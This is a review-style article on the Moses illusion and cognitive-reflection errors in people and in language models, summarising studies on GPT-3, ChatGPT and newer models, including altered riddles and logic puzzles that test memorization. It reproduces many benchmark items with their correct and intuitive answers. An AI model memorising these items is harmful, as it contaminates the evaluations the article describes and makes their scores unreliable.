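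The hard-to-read font has a similar problem. Song and Schwarz printed questions in gray script for some students and in plain black type for others. The students answered the Moses question and an ordinary one about which country is famous for cuckoo clocks, chocolate, banks and pocket knives. The script reduced correct answers to the ordinary question from 88 to 53 percent, the same drop as for the answer "two" to the Moses question. It seems to have made people distrust whatever answer came to mind first, which helps only if that answer is wrong. The experiment had 32 participants. In a second one, with 60, the script reduced "whale" or "fish" answers to the Joshua question from 47 to 23 percent, and the drop in correct answers to the ordinary question was too small to distinguish from chance.

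A general warning helps little, since nearly all these experiments include one and people still miss a quarter to a half of the false details. Experience with faulty questions helps more. According to *Memory and the Moses illusion*, people catch more errors when errors are more common. Expertise in the subject also reduces the illusion, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach, who cite Cantor and Marsh's *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion* (2017).

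Speckmann and Unkelbach found that people did no better when they could pick the correct response from a list. In the first experiment, students answered 49 percent of the distorted questions as if the false detail were correct, such as by choosing "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. In the second, 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk did so 53 percent of the time. Shuffling the options in the second experiment made no reliable difference, which ruled out the concern that participants had learned to favor the first option. When the researchers counted only the questions whose underlying fact a participant could supply afterward, the rate fell only from 54 to 52 percent.

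Two further experiments, with 613 students in the final samples, added financial incentives. Students in the high-pay group gained 30 cents for every correct answer and lost 30 cents for every wrong one, while the low-pay group gained or lost 15 cents. Out of 20 distorted questions, students fell for an average of 8.92 without this pay, 8.24 with low pay and 7.78 with high pay. This trend was statistically reliable in the pooled data, but only one of the two experiments showed it reliably on its own. Pay did not reliably increase the number of correct answers. Paid students chose "don't know" more often, which cost them nothing, so they may have become more careful with their money without getting better at noticing false details.

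If laziness were the main cause, even a modest payment of twelve euros should have removed more than about one error in eight. Payment made no difference to CRT scores in the pooled studies. Twelve euros may still be too little to show what people can do when a lot is at stake.

### Is "two" just a polite answer?

Perhaps people notice that the question says Moses instead of Noah and answer anyway. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people expect one another to cooperate in conversation. If a friend mixes up two names, answering the question she meant to ask is often more helpful than correcting her. On this view, "two" is a good answer to a badly worded question, and a psychologist who marks it wrong has misunderstood how people talk.

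Reder and Kusbit tested whether people notice the false name and politely correct it. They told one group to answer "can't say" to distorted questions, and the other to ignore any distortion and answer the question as intended. If people were noticing and correcting the false name, the second task should have been harder, because correcting it is an extra step. Instead, people were faster at the second task, and in the first experiment they got about 76 percent right, compared with between 42 and 62 percent for the group that had to report distortions. Speckmann and Unkelbach are not fully satisfied with this argument, because it assumes that people remember and follow the instructions, and ignoring distortions may be closer to how they normally read.

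The error is harder to explain as politeness when people have no question to answer. In Erickson and Mattson's second experiment, people judged whether statements were true or false, such as one saying that Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark. They still accepted 26.5 percent of the false ones. Kamas and colleagues asked 26 students only to flag faulty questions, without answering them, by pressing one button for "distorted" and another for "normal". These students took longer than students who also had to answer, yet they marked 38 percent of the distorted questions as normal, almost the same as the 37 percent that the other group answered as if nothing were wrong. Both figures include only questions for which the student later supplied the right fact. A student who had noticed the false detail would have had no reason to press "normal", because the only task was to report it.

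The same students also flagged 11 percent of the questions that had no false detail, so they were not simply reluctant to complain. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, the correct response was always on the screen, and answering "two" to be polite cost students in the paid groups money. Some people avoid options like "none of the above" in multiple-choice tests, but this is unlikely to explain an error rate near one half.

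These experiments don't rule out that some people who say "two" in casual conversation notice the wrong name and let it pass, and some may well do so. Cooperation could also contribute to the illusion less deliberately. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite a study by Lee, Kim and Schwarz in which a fishy smell, which people associate with suspicion, made participants better at catching false details. If suspicion makes people compare a question with memory more strictly, trust in the questioner may make them compare it more loosely and so miss the error.

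## Did language models make the same mistakes?

For a few years they did. The strongest models OpenAI offered before ChatGPT gave the intuitive but wrong answer to most trick questions, and did so more often than people do. Weaker models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor intuitive, and the ChatGPT models mostly answered correctly. All these models date from 2018 to 2023, so these results are now historical.

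### The first trials, on GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, after training it on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked it the bat-and-ball question. They wanted an example of the quick, unchecked output that they hoped to filter with a separate logic program. GPT-3 answered 10 cents. They then changed only the total price:

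| Total price | GPT-3's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | 10 cents | 5 cents |
| $1.20 | 20 cents | 10 cents |
| $1.30 | 30 cents | 15 cents |
| $1.70 | 70 cents | 35 cents |

GPT-3 answered with the total minus a dollar. Because its answer changed with the total, it can't simply have been repeating the "10 cents" of the published puzzle.

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 all three published CRT items, and it gave the intuitive answer to each. They also changed the first item to say that the bat cost a dollar more than the bat. This makes no sense, but GPT-3 still answered that the ball cost 10 cents. Its answer depended on the numbers and apparently not on the words relating them.

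The CRT items belonged to a set of twelve classic problems. GPT-3 solved six and made the usual human mistake on the other six, but small changes to the problems could disrupt this match with human answers. In one of the problems, the Wason card task, people see four cards marked A, K, 4 and 7 and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one face has an even number on the other. The correct choice is A and 7, but most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose correctly. When Binz and Schulz listed the same cards as 4, 7, A and K, it chose A and K, which is neither the correct answer nor the usual mistake. The order of the cards does not affect the correct answer, so GPT-3 may well have learned its first answer from text about the task.

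Testing GPT-3 on three published items could not settle whether language models share the human error. Three answers are too few to estimate a rate. The items are so well known that GPT-3's training text probably contained them, and since explanations of the bat and the ball usually mention both 10 cents and 5 cents, this could have made either answer more likely. All three items also involve arithmetic, so a model may get them wrong simply because it is bad at arithmetic. And results from a single model can't show whether the error grows or shrinks as models improve.

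### Two hundred new questions

Hagendorff and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. They prepared 50 new tasks of each of the three CRT types and 50 semantic illusions. They generated the bat-and-ball and machines types automatically, and freelance assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote the rest. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022), a preprint of the same studies that they later revised, lists every task and splits the results by type. In one task, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs 20 cents, not 40. In another, 7 people need 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the question is how long 4 people need for 4 jackets. The illusions include questions about which sport people play at Roland Garros in Italy and why Pablo Picasso cut off his ear.

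Ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, answered all 200 questions. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token, to 0. At that setting a model always chooses the most probable token, so it should give the same answer each time. The researchers scored the answers by hand.

For comparison, the researchers recruited 500 people in June 2023 through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person got one task of each CRT type and one illusion, then reported whether they had used a language model or other outside help. The researchers excluded the 45 who said yes. The remaining 455 solved 38 percent of the CRT tasks, close to the 41 percent in Frederick's original studies, so the new tasks seem to be about as hard as the old ones.

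| Respondent | CRT: correct | CRT: intuitive | CRT: atypical | Illusions: correct | Illusions: intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 26% | 64% |
| GPT-3-curie | 15% | 21% | 64% | 4% | 70% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 18% | 72% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 74% | 24% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 88% | 10% |

Curie and davinci-003 are versions of GPT-3, and davinci-003 is the larger and later one. In the paper, ChatGPT-4 scored 95 percent on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

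The percentages mean different things for people and models. The 55 percent for people comes from hundreds of individuals who each saw three CRT tasks. A model at temperature 0 is a single respondent that answers 150 tasks, and the 50 bat-and-ball tasks differ only in their objects and prices. Davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to all 50, which is in effect the same mistake repeated. The paper's significance tests treat the answers as independent evidence, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. This hardly matters for a gap as large as the one between 5 percent and 96 percent.

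The two illusion scores are also not quite comparable. Hagendorff and colleagues counted a model's answer as intuitive only if the model knew the underlying fact. They describe no such check for people, so some of the 64 percent of human answers counted as intuitive probably came from ignorance. For example, one question calls the soccer player Diego Maradona "the Silver Boy", and many people would not know he was nicknamed the Golden Boy. Davinci-003 may therefore have fallen for true illusions more often than people did by more than 8 points.

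### Atypical, then intuitive, then correct

The answers to one task of the lily-pad type changed from model to model. A colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The correct answer is 59 days and the intuitive one is 30. GPT-1 answered "a lot". GPT-2XL answered that the colony would take 60 days to double in size. GPT-3-babbage, a small version of GPT-3, answered about 10 days, and davinci-003 answered "30 days". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out an equation with powers of two, took the logarithm and got 59.

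The smallest models were too weak to make the human mistake. To give the wrong answer "30 days", a model has to connect "half" with 60 and divide. Babbage and curie each got 15 percent of the CRT tasks right, but some of these correct answers were accidents. Both models tended to repeat the number that occurs most often in the question, whatever the task. That number is the correct answer in tasks of the machines type, which accounted for all but one of their correct answers.

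Models began giving intuitive answers at a smaller size on the illusions than on the CRT. Babbage gave the intuitive answer to 46 percent of the illusions but to fewer than 5 percent of the CRT tasks, and curie did so for 70 and 21 percent. This makes sense if an illusion requires only one strong association, since a model can link the Sagrada Família with Antoni Gaudí long before it can subtract one price from another.

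Hagendorff and colleagues say that intuitive answers become more common as models grow in size and linguistic skill. Results for models from other developers suggest that skill matters more. Hagendorff and Fabi reported these results in a June 2023 preprint, using an earlier set of 200 questions. BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), gave 56 percent intuitive answers and 14 percent correct ones. The version of Meta's LLaMA they tested has only 7 billion parameters, yet it gave 63 percent intuitive answers and 6 percent correct ones.

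| Model | Bat-and-ball type: intuitive | Machines type: intuitive | Lily-pad type: intuitive | Illusions: intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 52% | 54% | 42% | 76% |
| LLaMA 7B | 88% | 52% | 38% | 74% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 100% | 66% | 94% | 72% |

So the error wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's models, and a small model could make it as readily as one 25 times larger.

The scores in this preprint differ from the published ones, mostly by a few points. Davinci-003 gave intuitive answers to 87 percent of the CRT tasks in the preprint and 80 percent in the published version. The one large difference is that ChatGPT-3.5 solved 78 percent of the machines tasks in the preprint but 24 percent in the later tests. The wording of these tasks changed in between. The preprint followed the order of Frederick's item ("If it takes 2 cleaners 2 hours to clean 2 rooms", how long do 5 cleaners need for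 5 rooms?). The later version asked the question first and gave the known case second. It also asked about the smaller group instead of the larger one, as Frederick's item does. Neither change affects the solution. If the wording caused the drop, ChatGPT-3.5's earlier success depended heavily on the familiar form of the puzzle, but OpenAI may also have updated the model between the two tests.

The published paper's title says that the human errors disappeared in ChatGPT. That is fair for ChatGPT-4, which gave no intuitive answers on the CRT tasks, but it overstates the improvement in ChatGPT-3.5. On the later version of the machines-type tasks, ChatGPT-3.5 gave the intuitive answer 44 percent of the time and solved 24 percent of the tasks, compared with 31 percent for people. Its overall score looked better because it solved every bat-and-ball task.

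Hagendorff and colleagues could only speculate about what had changed between davinci-003 and ChatGPT, because OpenAI published little about how it trained either model. They doubted that size was the reason, since ChatGPT-3.5 was a version of davinci-003 that OpenAI had trained further for conversation. They suggested that the newer models may have had more extensive training on human feedback or practice on similar puzzles. They were able to test a third possible explanation, which was that the newer models wrote out their reasoning.

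### What happens when the instructions change

Before ChatGPT, the models answered CRT tasks with a phrase or a single sentence. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote a chain of thought in 97 percent of its answers and ChatGPT-4 in 85 percent. To test whether this reasoning explained the ChatGPT models' success, Hagendorff and colleagues told an older model to reason in writing and told the newer ones not to. For the semantic illusions, they also tried giving a warning and worked examples.

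| Change | Model and questions | Correct | Intuitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" | davinci-003, CRT | 5% → 28% | 80% → 29% |
| Shortest possible answer, no explanation | ChatGPT-3.5, CRT | 59% → no reliable change | 15% → 11% |
| Shortest possible answer, no explanation | ChatGPT-4, CRT | 95% → 88% | 0% → 10% |
| Warning to check for invalid assumptions | davinci-003, illusions | 18% → 54% | 72% → 28% |
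| Ten or more solved examples | davinci-003, illusions | 18% → over 64% | |

Telling davinci-003 to use algebra reduced its intuitive answers by 51 percentage points but raised its correct answers by only 23, because the model often set up the wrong equation or solved it incorrectly. Atypical answers rose from 15 to 43 percent. In the preprint of June 2023, Hagendorff and Fabi had tried a vaguer instruction, to think step by step, and davinci-003 still gave the intuitive answer to 71 percent of the CRT tasks. Naming the method seems to have mattered, though the two instructions were tested on different sets of tasks.

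ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent of the tasks right when it was not allowed to explain its answers. This is better than one might expect, since a model that has to reply with only a price can't write out the equation first. Most of its new errors were the intuitive answers that people give, and all of these were on tasks of the bat-and-ball and machines types.

The overall figure for ChatGPT-3.5 combines two opposite changes. When it answered without explanations, its score fell from 100 to 80 percent on the bat-and-ball type and rose from 56 to 88 percent on the lily-pad type. Writing out the reasoning had evidently been hurting it on the lily-pad tasks. These can be solved quickly by subtracting one day from the total, but ChatGPT-3.5 tended to use exponents and logarithms, which gave it more chances to go wrong. Stupple and colleagues had noticed something similar in students, who took longest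 on the lily-pad question when they gave atypical answers.

So chain of thought accounts for only part of the improvement. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that the ChatGPT models had well-developed intuitions, in the sense that the first answer they produced was usually right. This is close to what Bago and De Neys found in people who answered "5 cents" under time pressure. Hagendorff and colleagues then tried to give davinci-003 the same ability by placing solved tasks of the same type before each new one:

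- On the machines type, its score rose from 2 to 92 percent after two examples. The model only has to repeat the time given in the question.
- On the lily-pad type, it rose from 12 to 92 percent after seven examples. The answer is the total time minus one unit.
- On the bat-and-ball type, it rose from 0 to 78 percent after 30 examples. The answer is half of what remains when the price difference comes off the total, or (1.10 − 1.00) / 2 = 0.05 for the bat and the ball.

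These gains show that a model can acquire the right "intuition" from examples alone, without any change to its parameters. It may need to learn very little to do so. Each rule gives the correct answer to every task of its type, so a model that recognized the type could apply the rule without representing anything about prices or lilies. Hagendorff and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, particularly the first two types, were schematic enough for some models to have solved them from memory.

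No such rule solves the illusions, because each depends on a different fact. A correction about Picasso's ear in the training data doesn't help a model answer a question about Roland Garros. Davinci-003 still improved a good deal when the prompt included a warning or examples. It clearly had the facts, since it could produce them once the prompt made an objection more likely.

But all 50 illusion questions contained errors, and so did all the examples. A model that has just read ten questions, each followed by an objection, may object to the eleventh even if nothing is wrong with it. Hagendorff and colleagues included no error-free questions as a check, so their results can't show whether davinci-003 became better at spotting errors or only more likely to object. This is less of a concern when the answer identifies the error, because a general tendency to object isn't enough to produce the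 right correction. For example, when asked who designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid, ChatGPT-4 replied that the church is in Barcelona and that Gaudí designed it.

Offering the correct response as an option also helped somewhat. In the June preprint, davinci-003 chose "The question contains an untrue assumption" for 40 percent of the illusions, compared with the 26 percent it answered correctly without options. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiments, people did no better with a list of options.

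### A human shortcut or an easier question?

Davinci-003 gave the same wrong answers as people, but it may have arrived at them differently. Hagendorff and Fabi looked into this by removing the phrase that makes each CRT task misleading:

| Type | Original task | Simplified task | Right answer to the simplified task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball | Two appliances cost $200, and one costs $40 more than the other | Two appliances cost $200, and one costs $40 | $160 |
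| Machines | 2 cleaners clean 2 rooms in 2 hours; how long do 5 cleaners need for 5 rooms? | How long do 2 cleaners need for 5 rooms? | 5 hours |
| Lily pads | Moss doubles daily and covers a rock in 264 days; when did it cover half? | The same, without the doubling | 132 days |

Davinci-003 solved 0, 12 and 4 percent of the original tasks, and 100, 86 and 98 percent of the simplified versions. Hagendorff and Fabi take this to mean that phrases such as "more than" lead the model to replace the task with an easier one, as people seem to do.

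The right answer to each simplified task is the intuitive answer to the original. A model that ignored "more than the rice cooker" would therefore answer $160 to both versions, failing the original and passing the simplified one. On the bat-and-ball type, davinci-003 gave the intuitive answers to all 50 originals and the same answers to the 50 simplified versions. Removing the phrase changed the correct answer but not the model's, so "more than" can't have triggered the error in the sense of changing what the model answered.

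The test shows that davinci-003 could subtract, but not whether it overlooked the comparison or could not use it. A student who can't set up the equation would produce the same results, since the simplified task is easier. De Neys and colleagues faced this problem with their own control question and learned more by asking people how sure they were. The probability that a model assigns to its answer might be a rough equivalent, but Hagendorff and Fabi compared only the answers.

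The earlier trials on GPT-3 support the view that the model ignored the comparison. Its answer changed when Nye and colleagues changed the total, but stayed the same when Binz and Schulz made the comparison nonsensical. Both results are explained if GPT-3 was subtracting one number from the other. But these studies didn't test the nonsense version on people, and some people might well answer "10 cents" too.

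A better reason to doubt that the shortcut was fully human is that awkward numbers, which make people stop and think, did not help the model. People make this mistake mainly when the wrong answer comes easily to mind, and they do far better on Frederick's banana and bagel problem. One task in the June preprint uses the same numbers as that problem: a book and a bag cost $37, and the bag costs $13 more than the book. Davinci-003 gave the intuitive answer to every task of this type, so it must have priced the book at $24 instead of $12.

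Hagendorff and Fabi propose an explanation for the illusions that resembles partial matching. The words of a question raise the probability of related words, so "church", "architect" and "Sagrada Família" together make "Gaudí" likely, and a single wrong city does little to lower that probability. They add that people seldom reply to a question by disputing it, so the human writing used to train models contains few such replies. Both ideas are plausible, but neither has been put to the kind of test that supports partial matching in people. In such a test, researchers would replace the false detail with a more distant one, as when Nixon takes the place of Moses, and check whether the model stops making the error.

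### Errors that people do not make

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave seven models twelve problems from the psychology of reasoning, ten times each, and found that most of the wrong answers were not the ones people give. They called an error human-like if it was the answer a known bias predicts. The other errors included faulty arithmetic, faulty logic and cases where a model reasoned correctly and then stated a different conclusion.

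| Model | Correct | Human-like error | Other error | No answer | Human-like share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 4% | 15% | 0% | 22% |
| Claude 2 | 65% | 13% | 22% | 1% | 37% |
| Bard | 59% | 8% | 33% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 22% | 44% | 1% | 33% |
| Llama 2 13B | 24% | 3% | 70% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 17% | 61% | 1% | 22% |
| Llama 2 70B | 20% | 0% | 38% | 42% | 0% |

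Llama 2 70B, the largest of Meta's three models, has such a low figure in the first column because it refused to answer many of the problems. Some correct answers also came with bad reasoning, and these made up 23 percent of all Bard's answers.

The two sets of results are compatible, partly because the questions differ. None of the twelve problems is a CRT item or a semantic illusion. Several require calculating a probability in multiple steps, such as the chance that a person with a positive AIDS test is infected. A model can make a mistake at any step and produce a figure that no bias predicts. In a CRT task of the bat-and-ball type, a single subtraction gives the tempting answer.

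The problems that most resemble trick questions, the Wason card task and the Linda problem, did produce human-like errors. Both have a single tempting wrong answer and need no calculation. The Linda problem asks whether an outspoken, politically active woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist, and it works like the question about Bill, the accountant who may play in a rock band. GPT-3.5 made 26 human-like errors in its 120 answers, at least 20 of them on the Linda problem and the two versions of the Wason task. All ten of Bard's human-like errors were on the original Wason task, where it gave the usual human answer in every run.

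The settings differed too. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi left each model at its default temperature because most users do, so chance played a part in every answer. The same model often solved a problem in one run and failed it in the next. Claude 2, for example, got the original Wason task right six times out of ten. At temperature 0 an unlikely answer never appears, but ten runs with some randomness will produce a few, many of them atypical.

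The most important difference between the studies is which models they tested. Hagendorff and colleagues found that intuitive answers peaked with the davinci versions of GPT-3. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested none of these. Their seven models were all later ones built for conversation, which tend to give long explanations. When davinci-003 had to write out its algebra, its errors also became less like the ones people make.

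Both teams tested GPT-3.5 in its chat form and got similar results. On the CRT tasks, it gave the intuitive answer 15 percent of the time and an atypical wrong answer 26 percent of the time, so about 37 percent of its errors were the ones that people make. On Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's problems, the share was 33 percent. The same model made few errors on the semantic illusions, but nearly all of them were the ones that people make, since these questions involve no calculation that could go wrong.

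## Have newer models outgrown the errors, or learned the puzzles?

By 2023, ChatGPT-4 solved nearly every CRT task that Hagendorff and colleagues gave it. Newer models may reason better and work out what a question means before they answer, or they may have learned the puzzles. The bat-and-ball question has circulated since 2005, usually with its solution, and a model trained on enough copies of the solution can reproduce it without doing any algebra.

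Testing a model with new numbers and objects can't show whether it has outgrown the error, because a model can learn a type of puzzle as well as a single item, as davinci-003 did with the machines type after two solved examples. A better test is an altered puzzle, a well-known puzzle changed so that the published solution no longer fits. For example, if the bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00, the ball costs 10 cents. A model that works from the text will give that answer, but one that has learned the original puzzle will answer 5 cents.

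If newer models reason better, they should do about as well on altered puzzles as on the originals, however famous the originals are. If they have learned the puzzles, their scores should fall on the altered versions, most of their wrong answers should be the originals' published solutions, and famous puzzles should cause the most trouble. Such models would see a trick in a question that has none, which is the opposite of the human error of overlooking a trick.

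### CRT tasks with the trick removed

*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to this test on CRT items. It evaluates an AI system called Jev on the 150 CRT tasks of Hagendorff and colleagues, presented as multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the correct answer, the intuitive answer and two other wrong answers, and appears with the options in four different orders. Jev chose the correct answer 99 percent of the time and the intuitive one 1 percent of the time.

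It also got 96 percent right on control versions in which the intuitive answer is correct. A system that had only learned to avoid the tempting option would have failed nearly all of these, so Jev's success on both versions is good evidence that its choices depended on the content of the questions.

This evidence comes from a single system, though, and the format made the tasks easier. Anyone who is offered "5 cents" can check it by adding 5 and 105, which takes less skill than working out the price themselves. The 150 original tasks have also been public since 2022, so later systems may have trained on them.

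### Thirty riddles and their literal twins

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough test of altered puzzles, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. The resulting "riddle riddles" look like riddles but need only a literal answer.

One of the original riddles asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. The solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is one night after Sunday, so the correct response is that there is nothing to explain. If a model's answer still mentions a horse named Sunday, the model has answered the original riddle instead of the altered one.

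Other pairs work the same way. "What do you call a fly without wings?" has the punning answer "a walk", but if the fly has wings, the answer is just "a fly". Something that lives when fed and dies when given water is fire, but if it thrives on water, it is a plant.

Nine models answered all 60 questions ten times each, which gave 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses, and its grades agreed closely with those of a human coder on a sample of 240. For comparison, 100 adults from Princeton University's participant pool each answered three real riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

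The models solved 84.9 percent of the real riddles and 50.7 percent of the altered ones. People did better on the altered riddles, solving 80.5 percent of them and 50.5 percent of the real ones. The table gives each model's accuracy and the share of real riddles it could complete almost word for word from the opening.

| Respondent | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Real riddles completed from memory |
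|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | |

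The wrong answers also fit the idea that models had learned the riddles. On altered riddles, 90.8 percent of the models' errors came from an inventive reading, such as a pun or an unusual name, when a literal one was enough. People gave inventive readings to only 11.6 percent of the altered riddles. Their typical mistake was to take a real riddle too literally, which accounted for 57.6 percent of their errors on real riddles.

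The researchers discarded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle, which lowered the human score on the real riddles. They could hardly exclude the riddles that the models already knew. This difference affects the comparison on real riddles only slightly, and it can't explain why people did so much better on the altered ones.

Scoring is a greater difficulty, because some of the altered riddles have more than one defensible answer. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept only one answer to each, but they found valid alternatives while grading and used the more lenient scores as their main result. Under that scoring, a model got credit for saying that the cowboy left on a Monday and that his horse was named Sunday. In another altered riddle, two fathers and two sons catch four fish and have one each. The expected answer is four people, but a grandfather, a father and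 a son could also have one each, with one fish left over. A few such disputes would not close a gap of 34 points, and the pattern was the same under the stricter scoring.

A defender of the models could also say that looking for a trick is reasonable, since nearly every text that looks like a riddle is one, and ending a question with "How is this possible?" implies that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues reply that even if this habit is statistically sensible, a model that follows it isn't checking whether the question contains a trick. The human results support their reply, since people saw the same wording and mostly gave the literal answer.

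### What memorization does to the score

The last column of the table comes from a direct test of memory. Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 percent of the words of a real riddle and told it to continue the text exactly. They chose 40 percent because a pilot test showed that 20 percent was often too little to identify the riddle, while after 60 percent the remainder was mostly a stock ending that a model could guess. They scored the overlap between the continuation and the true text from 0 to 1 and counted 0.8 or more as nearly verbatim. All nine models could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but there were other riddles that no model could complete.

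Across the nine models, those that recalled more riddles also solved more of the real ones, with a correlation of 0.88. This alone proves little, because a stronger model may be better at both remembering text and solving riddles.

The better a model could recall a particular riddle, the more likely it was to solve the real version and the less likely it was to solve the altered one. An increase of one standard deviation in recall multiplied the odds of success by 1.43 on real riddles and by 0.76 on altered ones. If a model had an even chance of solving an altered riddle, that increase would lower its chance to about 43 percent. Retrieval of a known answer can explain these opposite effects, but general ability can't, because it should help with both versions.

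But a model that has memorized a riddle can still solve an altered version of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each completed 43 percent of the riddles nearly word for word, as many as any model did, but Gemini solved 86.0 percent of the altered versions and Claude solved 34.6 percent. Without Gemini 3.1 Pro, the average on the altered riddles falls to about 46 percent.

It isn't clear what made the difference. Many newer models can write a long chain of thought before answering, which developers call thinking or extended reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used it in their experiment, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out. The other models ran on default settings. If some of these defaults included reasoning that the user doesn't see, that could have contributed to Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead. For the rest, the results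 mostly reflect quick answers and don't show how the same models would do with room to reason.

The results also concern riddles, which differ from CRT items. The solution to a riddle is usually a particular word or fact, such as a horse's name, so a model can do little except recall or guess it. A model that has forgotten the answer to a bat-and-ball question can still calculate it.

### Altered logic puzzles

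Logic puzzles are closer to CRT items because a model can work out their solutions. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles by hand, changing numbers or conditions so that the answer was different. They tested six closed models and five open ones. They use the term "phantom recall" for when a model confidently repeats a solution that no longer fits.

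In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle and each picks a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all go clockwise or all go counterclockwise, which are two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In a variant where all three ants go clockwise, the chance is 0, but models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4.

In another classic puzzle, a condemned man must choose between rooms, one of which contains lions that have not eaten in three years. That room is safe because the lions are dead. The variant changes three years to three days. All three companies' models still chose the lions' room, on the grounds that the lions would be dead or too weak to harm him. Lions easily survive three days without food, so this explanation plainly comes from the original puzzle.

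The closed models had all come out between October 2024 and May 2025. They were nearly perfect on the original puzzles but solved between 30 and 60 percent of the variants. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compared a model that reasons at length with one that does not from each company:

| Company | Reasoning model, variants solved | Other model, variants solved | Solved only by the reasoning model | Solved only by the other model |
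|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3: 89 of 149 (60%) | GPT-4o: 44 (30%) | 48 | 3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 87 (58%) | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 72 (48%) | 33 | 18 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 81 (54%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 69 (46%) | 37 | 25 |

The reasoning model did better in every row, and OpenAI's solved twice as many variants as its counterpart. The two models in each row also differ in other ways, such as age or size, which may explain some of the gain. The best reasoning model still missed 60 of the 149 variants. The five open models, mostly small, solved between 22 and 50 percent.

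Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a longer prompt, with instructions to read the problem twice, solve it step by step, check the answer against the question, and avoid memorized solutions and unstated assumptions. The open models improved by 5 to 10 percentage points, and the researchers put the gain for closed models at about 10 percent, but most of the gap remained. A model may be unable to detect when it is retrieving a memorized solution, in which case an instruction to avoid doing so would have little effect.

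Mukhopadhyay and colleagues say that people do significantly better than models on the variants, but they give no score for people who tried to solve them. The human figures in their charts come from graders who judged the models' answers. It seems obvious that most people would see that three ants going clockwise can't collide head-on, but it is less obvious that most would solve some of the other variants.

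For example, one variant describes a dog that crosses a river on a hot day "without getting a single fur wet". The original puzzle's published solution, that the river was frozen, no longer works in the heat. The new answer is that the dog is bald, a new trick that a person who had never seen the original could easily miss. In the variant with the lions, the safest room according to the answer key is the one full of fires, on the grounds that they are in fireplaces. The fireplaces appear only in a clumsy phrase that many people would misread.

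The ant puzzle has a similar weakness. In it, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which sounds like a mistake. One model said it would read this as the ants randomly picking a direction, then solved the original puzzle. This resembles answering "two" to the Moses question out of politeness, except that the model announced its correction. Wording that looks like a misprint may therefore explain some of the apparent phantom recall, but not the claim that lions die in three days.

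### Asked for a new puzzle, models supply an old one

Writing a CRT item requires different knowledge from solving one. In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the extended-reasoning version of Claude 3.7, to produce new items. The prompt told each model that it was an expert in designing such tests. A valid item had to be clear, need only simple mathematics, and have a single correct answer and a tempting wrong one. It could not copy or lightly rework a published CRT item. In half of the sessions the models had to invent items, and in the other half they had to find existing trick questions not already in a CRT.

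Only 59 of the 256 first attempts were valid. Models did better at finding questions (37 of 128) than at inventing them (22 of 128). The invented questions often failed because they varied only slightly from published items or required mathematics that was too difficult. The models then explained what had gone wrong and tried again. The average share of valid items rose from 23 to 44 percent, but 85 percent of the failed second attempts had the same fault as before. If their faults had been drawn at random from the same mix of failures, about 75 percent would have matched.

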